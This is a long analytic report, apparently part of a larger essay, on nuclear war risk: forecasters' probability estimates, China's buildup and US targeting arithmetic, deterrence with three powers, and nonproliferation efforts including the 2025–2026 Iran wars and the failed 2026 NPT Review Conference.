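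Multiplying the estimates for each threshold along a route gives the chance of passing them all. If each of the five estimates is 10 per cent, that chance is 1 in 100,000, and if each is 1 per cent, it is 1 in 10 billion. For one of the Chinese crises, participants' estimates of the chance of an attack on an American state ranged from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 10²¹ (a billion trillion).

The Carnegie Endowment argues that this spread comes mainly from real disagreement about how escalation works. Some of it probably comes from the method. Not all the forecasters were used to conditional probabilities, and leaving out a route that skipped thresholds amounted to giving it a probability of zero. The lowest estimates also don't account for the chance that the forecaster is wrong about how escalation works. A forecaster who sees a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and would put the risk at 1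 in 1,000 in that case, should give an estimate of at least 1 in 100,000.

People with good forecasting records have disagreed almost as much about real events. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

Workshop participants were also surprisingly sure of their own accounts. On average, each put 70 to 75 per cent of the chance of all-out war on a single route, but for every crisis the group named between five and eight different routes as the most likely. In about two-thirds of cases, they thought a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use of nuclear weapons in the region. This fits the 2024 survey, in which the median expert's answers imply only a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe after a deliberate attack. But the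 workshops counted a test explosion outside a country's own territory as nuclear use, and a war would be much easier to stop after that than after an attack on a city.

Participants agreed more about nuclear alerts. Their estimates implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that, if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, fewer than 100 people would have died by then. A government might order an early alert to show resolve, reassure its public or protect its missiles from attack. The Carnegie Endowment suggests trying to prevent such alerts, because governments have more experience with them than with anything that happens after the first nuclear explosion. The finding about alerts is one of the study's more useful results. When participants learned which step mattered most in their own estimates, they often struggled to think of a practical way to make it less likely.

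### Earlier surveys and forecasts from 2026

Experts have given estimates like these since at least the 1980s, but the questions differ so much that it is hard to see a trend.

| Year | Respondents | Event | Median | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
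| 2015 | 50 security experts | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 110 experts | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

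*Medians from Williams and colleagues. For the 2015 survey they also list a figure of 6.8 per cent by 2030, or 0.45 per cent a year.*

The 2005 group thought a nuclear attack was 20 per cent likely, and none happened. This is weak evidence against their judgement, because they thought that outcome was 80 per cent likely.

In 2022, superforecasters gave the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, the same yearly probability that superforecasters gave two years later to a war killing at least 10 million. The larger catastrophe should be considerably less likely. Russia's threats over Ukraine may have raised the 2022 estimates, and the two groups may have included different people. Forecasters may also settle on a small number that feels right and pay little attention to the size of the event. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that the 2022 forecasters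 gave much lower probabilities for human extinction through nuclear war by 2100, with medians of 0.074 per cent for superforecasters and 0.55 per cent for experts.

The newest surveys mostly ask people what they expect to happen, not how likely it is. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists from late 2025. Twenty-two per cent expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years, and most of those named Russia as a likely user. Seventy per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. The 22 per cent figure for nuclear use is not an estimate of the risk, because if every respondent thought nuclear use was 40 per cent likely, none of them would expect it.

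In the previous year's survey, the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025), 48 per cent of respondents expected nuclear use, according to press reports. Nothing in 2025 obviously halved the danger, so a change in the wording or in who answered may explain much of the fall. In a United Nations survey of about 1,300 people in early 2026, 36 per cent expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year. That question did not mention nuclear weapons, and the UN warned that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026).

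### Should such numbers guide policy?

Governments already use estimates of the chance of nuclear use. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a US intelligence estimate of a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Carnegie ties the estimate to a possible encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson, not to a threat to Crimea. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said in 2025 that even a rise from 5 to 15 per cent would have been extremely serious. These worries were partly why the United States hesitated to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

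Avoiding numbers is also risky, because people can misread words for probability. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30 per cent but told Kennedy it was "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. Williams and colleagues describe this case and cite a finding by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin that readers take "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

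Estimates are most useful when the same decision is right across their whole range. Williams and colleagues asked respondents how much six policies would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and how likely governments were to adopt them if given about three years to decide.

| Policy | Reduction in risk (experts) | Reduction in risk (superforecasters) | Chance of adoption (experts) | Chance of adoption (superforecasters) |
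|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews by every nuclear-armed state of the risk of accidental or mistaken use | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint rules on AI in NC3, with a pause on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
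| An end to the US president's sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty to stop making nuclear material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

*Median answers from Williams and colleagues.*

Superforecasters thought that a $500 million campaign would raise the chance of the communications network being adopted from 10 to 18 per cent, and that the network, if adopted, would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe killed 10 million people, the campaign would save about 800 lives on average, at roughly $600,000 each. Based on the experts' answers, it would save about 8,500, at roughly $60,000 each. US regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the campaign would be worth the money even if the superforecasters had exaggerated its benefit tenfold.

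This calculation depends on respondents being right that the network would help at all. Some pointed out that governments have ignored existing hotlines, or might use a new one to spread false information. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) warns that analysts often do not know whether a proposed measure, such as cutting arsenals, would raise or lower the risk. For example, the median respondent expected a small benefit from ending the president's sole launch authority, but 8 per cent of experts and 11 per cent of superforecasters thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, because it could slow a response or weaken deterrence. The median is a poor basis for a decision when the expected effect is this small and people disagree about whether the measure would raise or lower the risk.

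Forecasts about the next few weeks deserve more weight in decisions than longer-range ones, because researchers can check them and learn which forecasters are reliable. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* reports that during the fighting between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran in 2025, the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, produced estimates within 12 hours of events that might lead to escalation. Good forecasts of a border clash or an air strike can help a government decide which developments to watch, but they do not prove that the same forecasters can predict nuclear use.

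The Carnegie Endowment recommends that leaders ask for the full range of their advisers' estimates as well as the agreed figure, and ask each adviser how escalation would most likely happen. Two advisers who both say 10 per cent may have different wars in mind, and a step that prevents one could make the other more likely.

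## What changes when three countries have large nuclear arsenals?

China's nuclear arsenal is only a sixth the size of the American military stockpile, but it is growing faster than any other. American planners could once assume that a force large enough for Russia would also be large enough for China. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) argues that the United States now faces two nuclear-armed peers and must therefore change its forces and plans. Calling China a peer is an exaggeration for now, because, as Kristensen and colleagues point out, even the highest Pentagon projection, 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, is less than half the current American stockpile.

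### Why is China building more weapons?

Since 2020 China has been building three silo fields in its northern deserts, with 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, which need no fuelling before launch. It is also adding 30 silos for older liquid-fuel missiles. It is equipping its six ballistic missile submarines with a longer-range missile that can reach part of the continental United States from waters near China. By early 2025 China probably had five early-warning satellites.

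Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more ICBM launchers than Russia or the United States, but many are empty. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that more than 100 of the 320 new silos probably held missiles. In *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Korda (2026) could not confirm this from commercial satellite images, though the Pentagon may have had other intelligence.

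The Chinese government has barely acknowledged the silos. In a white paper of November 2025, it repeated that it keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires and will never use nuclear weapons first. According to Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026), it came closest to giving a reason for building them when it accused the United States of strengthening its "war-fighting capabilities" and deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and offence. It said it was therefore improving early warning, rapid response and the survivability of its forces.

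Much of what China has built fits that explanation. The silo fields are too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles to reach. Early warning would let China launch its missiles before incoming ones hit. The Pentagon thinks Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. The United States and Russia have kept the same option for decades. China would also take on the risk of false alarms, which the American warning system produced in 1979 and 1980, and China's system is much newer.

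American officials suspect that China also wants to be able to get its way in a crisis by threatening nuclear use. They point to its apparent interest in warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, which could help it control escalation in a regional war. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that Chinese leaders see a large arsenal as a general source of power that will make the United States accept China's rise, and that this belief matters more than any detailed plan for fighting a nuclear war. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that there was a single cause. Their list of likely motives also includes national prestige and improvements in the Russian and Indian arsenals.

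China's new silos and early warning don't show whether it wants only secure retaliation or also wants to make nuclear threats, because both require weapons that would survive an attack. The ability to destroy American missiles would be better evidence that it wants to make threats. Aiming two warheads at each of the 400 American ICBMs would take 800 warheads, about twice as many as China's ICBMs can now deliver. Filling every new silo with a single-warhead missile would raise the number they can deliver to only about 600. If China filled the silos with missiles carrying several accurate warheads, and kept building well past 1,000 warheads, the need for secure retaliation would no longer fully explain the buildup.

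The low-yield warheads are the best existing evidence that China is seeking leverage, since it does not need them to retaliate against cities. But it might want them to respond to a small American strike with a similar one. Nuclear threats during a crisis over Taiwan would reveal more about China's intentions than any of these weapons.

### How many warheads would it take to destroy the silos?

Planners often assign two warheads to each silo in case one fails or misses. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo and failures are independent, the silo has a 20 per cent chance of surviving one warhead and a 4 per cent chance of surviving two.

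| Warheads per silo | Warheads needed for 320 silos | Share of the 1,550 that New START allowed | Silos expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 21% | 64 |
| 2 | 640 | 41% | 13 |
| 3 | 960 | 62% | 3 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 83% | 0.5 |

Aiming 640 warheads at the new silos would leave 910 for Russia and every other purpose. Also targeting the 48 silos that China will eventually have for its older missiles would take 736 warheads in all.

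This exchange would strongly favor China. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a table by Kristensen and colleagues, lists only about 150 warheads for the 320 silos. The United States would not know for certain which silos were full, so it might use more than four warheads for each Chinese warhead it destroyed. If China launched on warning, the attack would hit empty silos. Kristensen and colleagues expect the silos to significantly affect American strike plans, but note that the United States does not have to be able to attack all of them at once.

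A counterforce requirement of this kind drives arms competition because each side's weapons become the other side's targets. If China adds one silo, the United States needs two more warheads. If the United States put those warheads on two new single-warhead missiles in silos, and China followed the same rule, China would need four more warheads and the United States would then need eight. The United States could slow this process by putting the extra warheads on submarines or existing missiles, which would create no new silos to attack, but China could still respond to the larger number of warheads.

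The requirement also makes a crisis more dangerous. If damage is proportional to the number of surviving missiles, destroying all but 13 of 320 would cut the damage to 4 per cent of what it would otherwise be. By the earlier formula for pre-emption, striking first would look better than waiting whenever a Chinese attack seemed more than 4 per cent likely. China's roughly 130 truck-mounted ICBMs make striking first much less attractive. If half of them survived too, about 79 of 450 missiles would be left, and the threshold would rise to about 17 per cent, even without counting submarines. Better tracking of the trucks, perhaps with AI, would lower the threshold again.

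Retaliation requires far fewer weapons than attacking an opponent's missile silos. A president who wanted to be able to hit 100 targets in Russia and 100 in China would need 400 warheads if half failed to survive or get through. American submarines carry roughly 950, though not all are at sea at once. Building more silos in China would not raise the requirement unless China also became better at destroying American submarines or intercepting their missiles.

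### The American strategy review

The United States may now relax its counterforce requirement. In March 2026 the Pentagon said it was conducting a nuclear strategy review in place of a full posture review, as Liang reports in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed the results in August. Colby wants limited options that a president could rationally use in a regional war, when the survival of the United States is not at stake. He also said that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, neither can "absolutely dominate". This came close to accepting that the United States is vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, which American governments have traditionally refused to do.

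NBC News reported that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation, which means destroying or intercepting enemy weapons to reduce the harm they can do. Colby said the review would not be made public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had finished it.

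The limited options probably mean more types of non-strategic weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). The United States already has the B61-12 bomb and the 8-kiloton submarine warhead, and the Navy plans to field a nuclear cruise missile by 2032. Correll argued that a greater variety would make an enemy less willing to use nuclear weapons regionally. Neither official made clear whether the United States might use the new weapons first.

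Supporters of a larger strategic force think Colby has the logic backwards. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) explains their view that a threat of limited use is credible only if the United States would also win at the next level of escalation, because otherwise the enemy can reply with a larger attack. This is Kroenig's argument for superiority, and it has the same weakness. Even in the second row of the table, 13 missiles survive, each with a warhead of several hundred kilotons, and they could kill millions of Americans. A president who expected to lose 13 cities would be unlikely to start a nuclear exchange over Taiwan. The best reason for wanting damage limitation is that, if a war came, it could save many more lives than those 13 missiles would take.

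Arms control advocates welcome giving up damage limitation, the part of the policy that those supporters dislike, but oppose adding tactical options. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that without damage limitation the United States would have no plausible reason to enlarge its arsenal in response to China or Russia, and that more tactical options would make nuclear war more likely. The first claim is slightly too strong, because the United States might still want extra warheads to deter Russia after a nuclear war with China, though the 910 left over in the example would be plenty for retaliation.

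Congress may enlarge the force whatever the review recommends. It has funded the reopening of missile tubes that the Navy closed on its submarines to comply with New START. Four tubes on each of 14 submarines would hold 56 more missiles, or 224 warheads at four per missile. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on land-based missiles. Ankit Panda, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that the administration was postponing the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at the same time, and would not necessarily give up the ability to limit damage from either.

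### Missile defence

Missile defences threaten a nuclear power most when its enemy might also strike first. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, built to stop a few missiles from North Korea. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage only 11. That would do little against a full Chinese attack, but it is almost enough for the 13 silo-based missiles that survive the strike in the example. American planners would worry about the missile-carrying trucks and submarines they had missed, but Chinese planners have to consider that the strike and the interceptors might both work.

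In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious system, now called Golden Dome, to defend the United States against missiles from any adversary. Earlier administrations had relied on deterrence against Russia and China. Trump put the cost at $175 billion that May. The plan includes interceptors that would hit missiles soon after launch, but they would circle the Earth in low orbit, so few would be near China's silos at any moment. If one in 500 was close enough, stopping 20 missiles launched together would take 10,000 interceptors. China fired several ICBMs in quick succession in a December 2024 test. It has also tested a weapon that flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world before releasing its glide vehicle near the target, which could help it avoid defences that expect missiles over the Arctic.

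Missile defences are more promising against limited nuclear use. A state that wanted to fire one missile as a warning might have to fire several to be sure one got through, and the larger attack would be harder to pass off as limited. A modest system around bases and command posts could provide this benefit without threatening China's ability to retaliate. A system meant to protect the whole country would threaten that ability, and China would have to respond years before anyone knew how well the system worked.

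### How a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear

Suppose China invades Taiwan and the United States intervenes. Chinese missiles hit American bases in Japan and Guam, and American forces attack missile launchers on the Chinese mainland, including DF-26s, which can reach Guam. Some DF-26s are nuclear and some are conventional. China has about 300 DF-26 launchers and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for them. If a third of the launchers had a nuclear role and were mixed randomly with the rest, destroying five would mean an 87 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher. China may keep most of its nuclear units separate, which would reduce that chance, but one brigade reportedly has both roles.

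China's leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on their nuclear forces, despite China's no-first-use policy. China would probably put its nuclear forces on alert first. Because most of its warheads are in storage, an alert would mean moving many of them at once. American intelligence would have to judge whether this was a precaution or preparation for an attack.

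The danger would increase if the invasion were failing. The Pentagon thinks China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. China might explode a small weapon near American ships and demand that they withdraw. Colby (2026) acknowledged that an opponent fighting near home may care more about the outcome than Americans do. If losing Taiwan would be a tenth as bad as nuclear war for China's leaders and a hundredth as bad for America's, the brinkmanship formula implies that China should accept up to a 9 per cent risk of nuclear war and the United States only 1 per cent.

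Colby wants the new options to make a limited American nuclear response believable, so that China never uses nuclear weapons first. But even a small strike on the mainland could look like the start of an attack on China's silos, and China would have only minutes to decide whether to launch. A strike on ships at sea would carry less of this risk. The United States could also use nuclear weapons first, for instance after losing several aircraft carriers, and Kristensen and colleagues think both countries keep that option open.

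The United States could lower the risk by not attacking China's DF-26 bases and early-warning radars, but some of the missiles would then keep hitting US forces. Whether it could win a conventional war under that restriction probably matters more than how many small nuclear weapons it has.

### Is deterrence among three powers less stable?

Equal numbers of warheads can satisfy two nuclear powers, but not three. Suppose Russia has 1,550 deployed warheads, China has 600, and the United States wants to match their combined total. It builds up to 2,150. If Russia insists on equality with the United States, it also builds up to 2,150, and the United States now needs 2,750. As long as China has any warheads, the United States and Russia cannot both be satisfied.

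This is a good argument that three-way arms races are harder to stop, but only among states that want to match or disarm each other. We can infer little from it about whether any of them would start a war. A third power may even discourage a first strike, because a country that used 640 warheads on China would have fewer left to face an undamaged Russia. During the Cold War, neither superpower had to worry as much about a third country.

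If Russia and China act together, the United States faces something close to a two-sided contest with a larger opponent. Hans Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that part of Russia likes China's build-up because it helps Russia stand up to the United States. In 2019 Putin said that Russia was helping China build an early-warning system. But China's DF-26 missile can reach much of Russia, and the two countries fought on their border in 1969, so Russian planners also have reasons to watch the build-up. The United States also has to consider that Russia might attack a NATO member while American forces are busy in Asia, even without coordinating with China.

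False alarms are probably the most serious new danger in a crisis. American ICBMs launched at China would fly over Russia. Russian radar operators would see hundreds of missiles approaching and have a few minutes to work out that Russia was not the target. Missiles from submarines in the Pacific could avoid most of Russia, but using only those would leave the United States with fewer of the weapons most likely to survive a Russian attack.

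## Can the spread of nuclear weapons be stopped?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and no state has joined the list since North Korea's first test in 2006. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory. The spread has been much slower than Kennedy feared, but two wars over Iran's nuclear programme and growing doubts about American protection have given several governments new reasons to want a bomb.

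### The treaty bargain and its inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they may use civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A party can leave with three months' notice.

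The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that non-nuclear states keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium, which are the hardest parts of a bomb to obtain because the plants that produce them are expensive and hard to hide.

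The treaty does not forbid enrichment, so a state can legally do most of the work of making bomb material. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share by removing other atoms. If no uranium-235 is lost, a plant must remove about 809 of the 1,000 atoms to reach 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations. It must remove another 179 to reach 60 per cent, but only about 4 more to reach 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons.

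Ordinary inspections also miss what a state does not declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme alongside the sites they visited. The IAEA then created the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. More than 140 states have the protocol in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026). Iran is not applying it, and the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, says that until Iran does, the agency cannot credibly rule out secret nuclear work there.

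### Guarantees, sanctions and export controls

Security guarantees reduce a state's need for its own nuclear weapons. In a 2014 statistical study, Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states with a guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to seek them. Guarantees also give the protector leverage. The United States stopped South Korea's weapons programme in the 1970s partly by threatening to withdraw its support. But Britain and France built nuclear weapons despite their alliance with the United States, and weaker promises have a poor record. When Ukraine gave up its warheads in 1994, it received assurances about its borders but no promise of defence, and Russia invaded it twenty years later.

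Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work mainly by deterring states from starting a nuclear weapons programme, so they look ineffective if one counts only the states they were imposed on. In the late 1970s, American laws made the threat of sanctions much more credible. States that depended on the United States then had too much to lose, so only isolated governments went ahead, and these were the least likely to give in. This explains why sanctions failed against North Korea and why so few states followed its example. The argument is hard to prove, because nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to start, and more states were joining the NPT in the same years.

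Export controls make a nuclear weapons programme slower and more expensive. Supplier states began to coordinate them after India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The controls did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that many developing states could build enrichment plants without foreign help, which would make their political decisions matter more than their access to imports.

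Suppliers can also use nuclear exports as leverage to get better inspections, but the United States may be giving up that leverage. A nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, which could take effect in December 2026 unless Congress blocks it, does not require an Additional Protocol, which would allow stricter inspections. The Saudi crown prince has threatened to build a bomb if Iran does. The Arms Control Association argues that the agreement will make it easier for Iran, which refuses to be singled out, to reject the stricter inspections.

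### Iran from the 2015 deal to the war of 2026

Iran is the main test of whether negotiated limits or force works better. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), Western officials suspect Iran had a secret weapons programme until 2003, and its failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites is still in dispute. Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018 describe a focused effort to produce and test weapons. Bunn concludes from them that Iran had made more technical progress than outsiders knew and that some of its facilities had escaped detection.

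In the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it and accept much closer inspection, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and in 2021 it started producing the 60 per cent enriched uranium that worries inspectors today.

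The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites, and they still do not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

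Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA considers this potentially enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, JNS reports. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile for almost 18 months. In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that attacks and threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS.

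The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, after three rounds of US-Iranian talks. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. A memorandum in June was supposed to end the war and open 60 days of negotiations. It called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The talks stalled, and by October both sides were threatening to escalate.

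In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, its first referral in twenty years. After the 2006 referral, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto any action by the council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has offered to accept inspections as part of a wider agreement.

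Such an agreement looks unlikely soon. In November, Trump said the United States did not need one and told Vice President JD Vance, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, to focus on domestic matters. The day after Trump's announcement, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran is thought to keep much of its enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that inspectors fear Iran is moving some of the uranium to the uninspected plant. The traffic could also have an innocent explanation, but inspectors cannot be sure without a visit.

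### Did force delay an Iranian bomb?

Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear program only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

Earlier air strikes had mixed results. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann reviewed attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War and found that some had delayed the target's programme, but in conditions that would be hard to repeat. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. The Islamic State group later captured the surrounding region, so that strike may have prevented the group from seizing a reactor, which could have been worse than Syria building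 a bomb.

The 2025 strikes on Iran reduced its ability to make a bomb. Bunn judges that enrichment has stopped, but that Iran still has centrifuges and enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* quotes a statement that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June 2025. Fear of another attack may be one reason. DW reported that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation complained, "Every day we are told if you touch anything, you'll be attacked."

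The same threats give Iran a stronger motive to build a weapon. If Iran had a 5 per cent chance of building one each year without the strikes, its chance over ten years would be about 40 per cent. If the strikes cut the annual chance to zero for two years but raised it to just over 6 per cent for the next eight, the ten-year chance would be the same. Bunn guesses that Iran is now more likely to have nuclear weapons in ten years than it was before the wars.

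That is a guess. The case for the strikes would be stronger if Iran had been about to build a bomb in 2025, but the public evidence does not suggest that it was. Even in March 2026, the annual American threat assessment did not indicate that Iran had decided to make one. Pezeshkian still denies wanting one, but debate about building a weapon and leaving the NPT is growing in Tehran. Bunn considers the 2026 war less effective than the 2025 strikes at reducing Iran's nuclear capabilities, so it gave Iran more reason to build a bomb without much further delaying its ability to do so. The attacks have also left inspectors unable to monitor the uranium, which makes it harder to tell whether another attack is necessary.

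### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let its inspection agreement take effect until 1992. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declaration that year. The Clinton administration considered bombing its main nuclear site in 1994, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. North Korea agreed that year to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested its first weapon in 2006.

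The 1994 agreement delayed the plutonium programme by eight years without a war, although it did not stop the secret work on uranium. Since then, as Bunn notes, agreements, sanctions and threats have all failed. North Korea still produces material for its arsenal of about 60 warheads, and China and Russia protect it from stronger pressure. Iranian leaders have almost certainly noticed that North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked, whereas Iran stayed in the treaty and has been bombed two years in a row. Iraq and Libya were also attacked after giving up their programmes. But North Korea had artillery and a border with China to deter an attack long before it had a bomb. Iran might not survive the months between deciding to build a bomb and having a usable one.

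### Would more nuclear states mean more peace?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful. He reasoned that even a weak or reckless government wants to survive, and that a few weapons that might get through are enough to deter an attack. In 2012 he argued that an Iranian bomb would balance Israel's and stabilise the Middle East.

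Scott Sagan replied that organisations, not perfectly rational states, control nuclear weapons. Armed forces may favour attacking a rival before it is ready, neglect to protect their own weapons or hide accidents from their leaders. New nuclear states may also have weak civilian control and little money for safety. Waltz answered that small arsenals are easier to guard and that governments with the most to lose will take care.

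History supports parts of both arguments. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a full-scale invasion, but India and Pakistan have fought each other repeatedly, and India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022. Even a small added risk of nuclear war could outweigh the benefit of preventing a conventional one. Suppose two rivals have a 20 per cent chance of fighting a conventional war that would kill 500,000 people. If nuclear weapons prevented that war, they would save 100,000 lives on average. But if a nuclear war between the rivals would kill 27 million, an added risk of 0.4 per cent would cancel the benefit. Nine nuclear powers form 36 pairs, and fourteen would form 91. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but each new arsenal would add its own risk of accidents and false alarms.

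### The 2026 Review Conference

Parties to the NPT normally meet every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to a decision. He then asked for agreement on at least improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked this, according to *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (Chatham House, 2026).

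Iran was one of several disputes. Viet had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Many other states see this as a breach of the bargain. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) cites the expiry of New START, China's build-up and France's decision to enlarge its arsenal.

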